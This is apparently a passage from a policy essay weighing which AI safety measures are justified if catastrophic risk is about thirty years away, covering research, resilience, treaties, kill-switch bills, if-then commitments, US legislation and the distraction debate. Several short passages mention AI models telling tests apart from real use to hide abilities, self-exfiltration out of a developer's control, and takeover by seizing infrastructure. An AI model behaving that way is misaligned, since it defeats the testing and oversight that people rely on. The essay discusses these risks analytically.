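Here the distant danger changes only the decision on inspections. Incident reporting is already worth its cost, and the ban costs too much even when the distant danger is counted. The extra 3 could still justify running the reporting scheme for longer or collecting more data.

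Real measures differ in more than cost. The ratings in the next table are rough judgements, and a badly designed version of any measure would do worse.

| Measure | Cost now | Ease of reversal | Lead time | Value if the distant danger never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Low | Easy | Years for results, decades for a mature field | More reliable AI products |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | Low | Easy | A year or two, longer for a useful record | Evidence about fraud, hacking and ordinary faults |
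| Expertise inside government | Low | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild | Five to ten years | Better regulation and purchasing |
| Resilient infrastructure | Medium to high | Money mostly unrecoverable | Five to twenty years | Protection against ordinary attacks and breakdowns |
| Treaties and verification | Low to medium | Hard | Ten years or more | Some protection against other states' misuse of AI |
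| Legal power to halt development | Low until someone uses it | Easy to repeal | One or two years | A way to stop a dangerous model sooner |
| Limits on capability | High | Easy to repeal, but lost progress stays lost | Short at home, long between countries | Small, apart from slower disruption |

### Research, monitoring and expertise

Companies already pay for research that keeps their current systems under control, because customers avoid products that misbehave. They have less reason to fund work that will be useful only after those products are obsolete, such as explaining how training gives a system its goals. A distant risk is therefore mainly a reason for governments to fund basic research and train researchers, while leaving companies to fix most problems in current models.

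Nearer dangers are enough to justify incident reporting, but a scheme aimed only at them would record sudden events and miss gradual changes, such as a ministry handing one more kind of decision to AI. A danger that builds up over decades is a reason to ask the same questions every year, including some with no urgent use, such as how often officials overrule an AI's advice. Starting late would leave permanent gaps in the record, because nobody in 2045 can go back and measure how much people relied on AI in 2027.

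Governments also need experts now, if only to judge what companies tell them. The long horizon is a reason to offer them permanent careers rather than short secondments. An official who joins at 28 in 2027 will be 57 in 2056, and could be the only one who remembers why a rule exists. They could also help with the 30-year risk assessments that US law already requires.

### Resilience

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the science of AI risk for governments, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They expect safeguards to fail sometimes, so they also look at ways to make society more resilient, such as stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats.

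Hackers and storms are already good reasons to make infrastructure resilient. A distant AI risk matters most when a government is building something that will last. A waterworks that opens in 2030 may still be running in 2060, and its designers can include manual controls that work without AI. Suppose these controls add $1 million to the original cost but would cost $5 million to install 20 years later, or about $2.8 million in today's money at a 3% discount rate. Including them from the start is then cheaper on average if there is more than a 36% chance that the operators would otherwise have to add them.

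Resilience can't undo extinction, but it could make a takeover harder if AI systems had to seize power stations or communications on the way.

### Treaties and verification

A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is no use against a danger that arrives in two, so slow measures are more attractive when the danger is further away. Of the seven measures, the case for treaties and verification probably strengthens the most if the danger is thirty years away.

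The treaty that bans all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, but thirty years later it has still not entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Yet the monitoring network that governments built for it works, and it detected North Korea's tests. This suggests that it is worth developing ways to verify limits on AI, such as inspecting data centres, before rivals agree on what the limits should be.

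Countries can make smaller agreements before they negotiate a treaty limit on AI. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to the International Health Regulations, which set deadlines for countries to report disease outbreaks, and to the standard scale nuclear regulators use to classify accidents. Neither requires countries to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much was enough, even among people who wanted it to succeed. A treaty limit would face the same difficulty, because nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins.

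### Halting and limiting AI

A power to halt AI development does little harm until a government uses it, and a dangerous model could appear next year, so the case for the power doesn't depend on what might happen in the 2050s. The long-run risk matters more for how legislators word it. Under the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House, the government could stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Representative Sara Jacobs. That test protects companies from arbitrary orders. But a gradual loss of human influence might never be immediate enough to meet it, so legislators need a separate procedure for slow dangers, with more time for evidence and appeal.

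A legal power also needs a technical means of carrying it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to retain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Such a switch may become less useful over time. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) they have published. And if hospitals and power grids come to depend on a system, a minister may not dare to use the switch. The distant risk therefore strengthens the case for fallbacks such as the waterworks' manual controls.

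Limits on AI capability are the hardest measures to justify by a distant risk alone. They delay medical and scientific progress immediately, and if the dangerous systems are thirty years off, a government can usually impose the limits later. The argument for imposing them now depends mostly on the danger being near, or on dependence on AI becoming irreversible long before the catastrophe.

A ban on superintelligence alone is a partial exception. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent one in September, along with a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). People who think superintelligence is thirty years away should expect such a ban to do little harm for most of that time, since it would forbid something nobody can yet build. It might also be easier to pass before an industry depends on the technology.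 But superintelligence is hard to define, and too broad a definition would stop useful systems now, while a narrow one would let developers work around the ban by the 2050s.

### How much evidence should come first?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a policy.

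If a danger is thirty years away, governments have less need to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late, provided they use the time for research. The extra time helps less if the harm builds up slowly and becomes irreversible before the evidence is conclusive.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell add that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies decide what to publish about their systems and researchers find it easier to study measurable harms that have happened before. A government that demands proof before acting will therefore tend to overlook unprecedented dangers. The bias can also favor alarming results, since they attract more attention than dull ones. To get better information, Casper and colleagues propose registration of models, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and documented shutdown procedures.

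An if-then commitment is meant to escape the dilemma by settling the response before the evidence arrives. A company might promise not to release a model without specified safeguards if tests show that it could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. People who disagree about whether this will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contrasts commitments of this kind with rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The difference matters most when evidence is missing, because the company can then carry on under an if-then commitment but has to stop under a rule of the second kind.

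Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. Mengesha credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers and firm promises to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. But each company wrote its own policy, and Anthropic has noted that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor crosses a threshold without them. The policies also lack a clear trigger for some cases, such as a model that copies itself out of the company's control but cannot improve itself.

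Mengesha proposes a public registry to fill the gap. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the conditions they had named occurred. Nobody has tried this, and firms have good commercial reasons to keep their plans vague. But over thirty years a registry has an advantage over company promises, because companies close, merge and rewrite their policies, while an authority can require whoever is running the systems to file again.

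The weak point of any if-then commitment is detecting when its condition has been met. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities escape detection. If an AI conceals what it can do, a commitment that relies on testing may never take effect. If-then commitments are therefore a good response to dangers that testing can reveal, but they don't replace research on the others.

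Narayanan and Kapoor are much more doubtful about restrictions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades because people and organisations change slowly. They think this slow pace leaves time to adapt, and want governments to build resilience and reduce uncertainty. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because relying on a handful of providers would create single points of failure. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

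The recent speed-up in AI research doesn't refute the argument that AI will spread slowly, because that argument is mainly about how fast society adopts AI. A more serious problem is that slow adoption doesn't guarantee safety, since gradual disempowerment would happen through this slow spread. Even Mengesha, who wants far more resilience, thinks prevention comes first for existential risk.

The two camps agree on much in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government. Kapoor and Casper both belonged to the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The camps disagree mainly over limits and halts, which are the measures hardest to justify by a distant risk alone.

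### What experts thought could pass

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US specialists in AI technology and policy to judge 11 kinds of measure, using the Delphi method over three rounds in January and February 2025. The specialists considered the desirability and feasibility of most measures uncertain, and by the last round they were more sceptical about the feasibility of most.

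They saw the most promise in rewarding people who find and disclose risks, and in voluntary safety standards. They saw the least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest starting with steps that do not need the federal government, and with legal protection for researchers who test AI systems for faults.

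Twenty-four specialists cannot represent a whole field, and the politics have changed since they answered. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described President Trump as opposed to regulation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Less than two years earlier, the specialists had put mandatory audits among the least promising measures.

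They may still be right about Congress. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A five-to-ten-year forecast, though, covers at most a third of a thirty-year period. Voluntary standards may be the best that advocates can get in 2027, but a government that expects danger in the 2050s has time to turn them into law.

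### The bills before Congress

As of December 2026, there are three leading bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of these models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

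A law's usefulness against a danger in the 2050s depends more on whether it will still fit the technology then than on how strict it is now.

| Provision | Bill | Likely use in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator in the Commerce Department | All three | High, if it keeps its staff and budget |
| Approval before a model's release | MONITOR | Moderate, since a dangerous system might do harm inside the company first |
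| Government evaluators inside companies, testing before internal use | SAFE AI | High, if their tests keep up |
| Developers' liability for harm that their models' unintended actions do to others | SAFE AI | High for smaller disasters, none after extinction |
| Power to bound the growth of capabilities and require human oversight | SAFE AI | High, because a later regulator can decide whether to use it |
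| Freedom for states to pass stricter laws | All three | Moderate, as a backup if the federal regulator weakens |

Legislators can prepare for a distant danger without imposing the full burden of regulation now. For example, they could let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The law would set no fixed limit, so its burden would depend on what the regulator does. The same flexibility would let a hostile or captured regulator do nothing.

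Rules that name today's tests, documents or types of company will probably become outdated much faster. The original FRONTIER Act scaled developers' duties to their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That makes sense while only a few companies can afford to train the best models, but a small firm might be able to train a dangerous one in 2050.

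Hashim and colleagues see delay as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. The delay is a serious flaw if a takeover could come within three years. If the danger is thirty years away, 18 months is only a twentieth of the time available, and a careful start might be worth the wait. A legislator who takes both possibilities seriously would want the emergency powers to take effect at once, as they nearly do in the draft, and could accept a slower start for the rest.

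None of the three bills is law. This Congress ends in early January, and any bill not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. A statute would still probably outlast an executive policy. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach to releases into law.

### Do distant risks crowd out present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and discusses. The present harms that concern critics include biased decisions about jobs and loans, fake pornography and misinformation.

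AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, makes a fuller version of the argument. It accepts that long-term risks are serious and that future people matter. Its target is the reasoning that many longtermists use, which Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, criticise in several steps:

1. People who assume that AGI is coming ask how to control it. They stop asking whether anyone should build it, who should decide and under what constraints.
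2. Multiplying even a 1% risk of extinction by endless future generations produces a number that outweighs anything happening to people now. Violations of basic rights drop out, although many moral views hold that no benefit elsewhere can make up for them.
3. Money and influence follow the number. Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to research on aligning AI, and a fellowship it funded placed an adviser with a senator who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI.
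4. AI companies benefit, because they can look responsible by funding research on a future danger while avoiding accountability for the harm they do now.
5. The neglect may itself be dangerous. Rights violations can erode democracy, and a society that can no longer cooperate will be worse at handling any catastrophe.

Loi and colleagues conclude that work on near risks and work on distant ones could in theory inform each other, but not while one side uses a method that always lets it win.

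This is a strong objection to the astronomical argument for longtermism. It is much weaker against the case for protecting people who will be alive in 30 or 50 years. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can weigh that protection against other programmes and sometimes reject it. The $336 million is not evidence that anyone took money from work on present harms from AI, because the donors might otherwise have spent it on malaria.

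The suspicion of companies has some support. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that in October Anthropic promised to revise a leaked draft of an AI safety bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. But the people who objected were worried about catastrophe. Measures such as liability and limits on growth would also threaten revenue directly, so concern about distant risks does not always suit the industry.

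### Testing the distraction argument

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

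The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

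The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall.

| Rating of immediate harms after existential headlines | Experiment | Change | P-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, five-point scale | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
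| Capability, five-point scale | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, ten-point scale | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, ten-point scale | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, ten-point scale | Second | -0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, ten-point scale | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the correction allows for the many comparisons. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment favours the distraction argument, and its p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The fall did not recur in the third, larger experiment, and a calculation from the published figures suggests that experiment's results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. Participants in all groups still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

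A few headlines do not seem to make the public forget about bias or job losses. But participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could give both kinds of harm the top rating, whereas people setting a budget have to choose between them. The researchers also collected rankings, petition signatures and views on policy in some of the experiments, but their main results cover only the ratings. They did not study officials, journalists or donors, or the effect of years of coverage. And because the likelihood question covered only ten years, the experiments provide little evidence about how people weigh a danger thirty years away.

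The distraction argument is most plausible where time or money is fixed. If eleven AI bills are waiting for a vote in the House, a week spent on one can't be spent on the others. Researchers could test the argument by comparing how committees, regulators and research funders divided their time and money before and after existential risk became prominent, a comparison that a public survey can't replace.

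### Who gets to decide?

Loi and colleagues also object on democratic grounds. A small circle of companies, donors and researchers has greatly influenced which AI dangers governments discuss, and its formulas can make a political choice look like a technical one. A thirty-year horizon makes this worse, because officials can defend almost any measure by citing a predicted catastrophe that nobody can check, and because a lasting law also binds people too young to vote on it.

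The usual reply is that many measures address both present harms and long-run risks. Outside audits can uncover discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, and whistleblower protection covers staff who report either. Loi and colleagues themselves want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". Voters may also be more willing to act than the objection implies. *Transformer*, the newsletter Hashim and colleagues write for, published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown, though answers to such questions can depend heavily on wording.

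The reply fails for measures that mainly address the distant danger, such as research on AI that hides its aims or international inspection of data centres. Ministers have to defend the cost of these measures openly and let legislators vote on it, ideally every few years. Even a shared measure can favour one side in its details. If a reporting law defines an incident as a model evading its developer's control, it will not help a woman who was refused a loan by a biased system. A broader definition would cover her as well, but it would give the regulator more reports to read.
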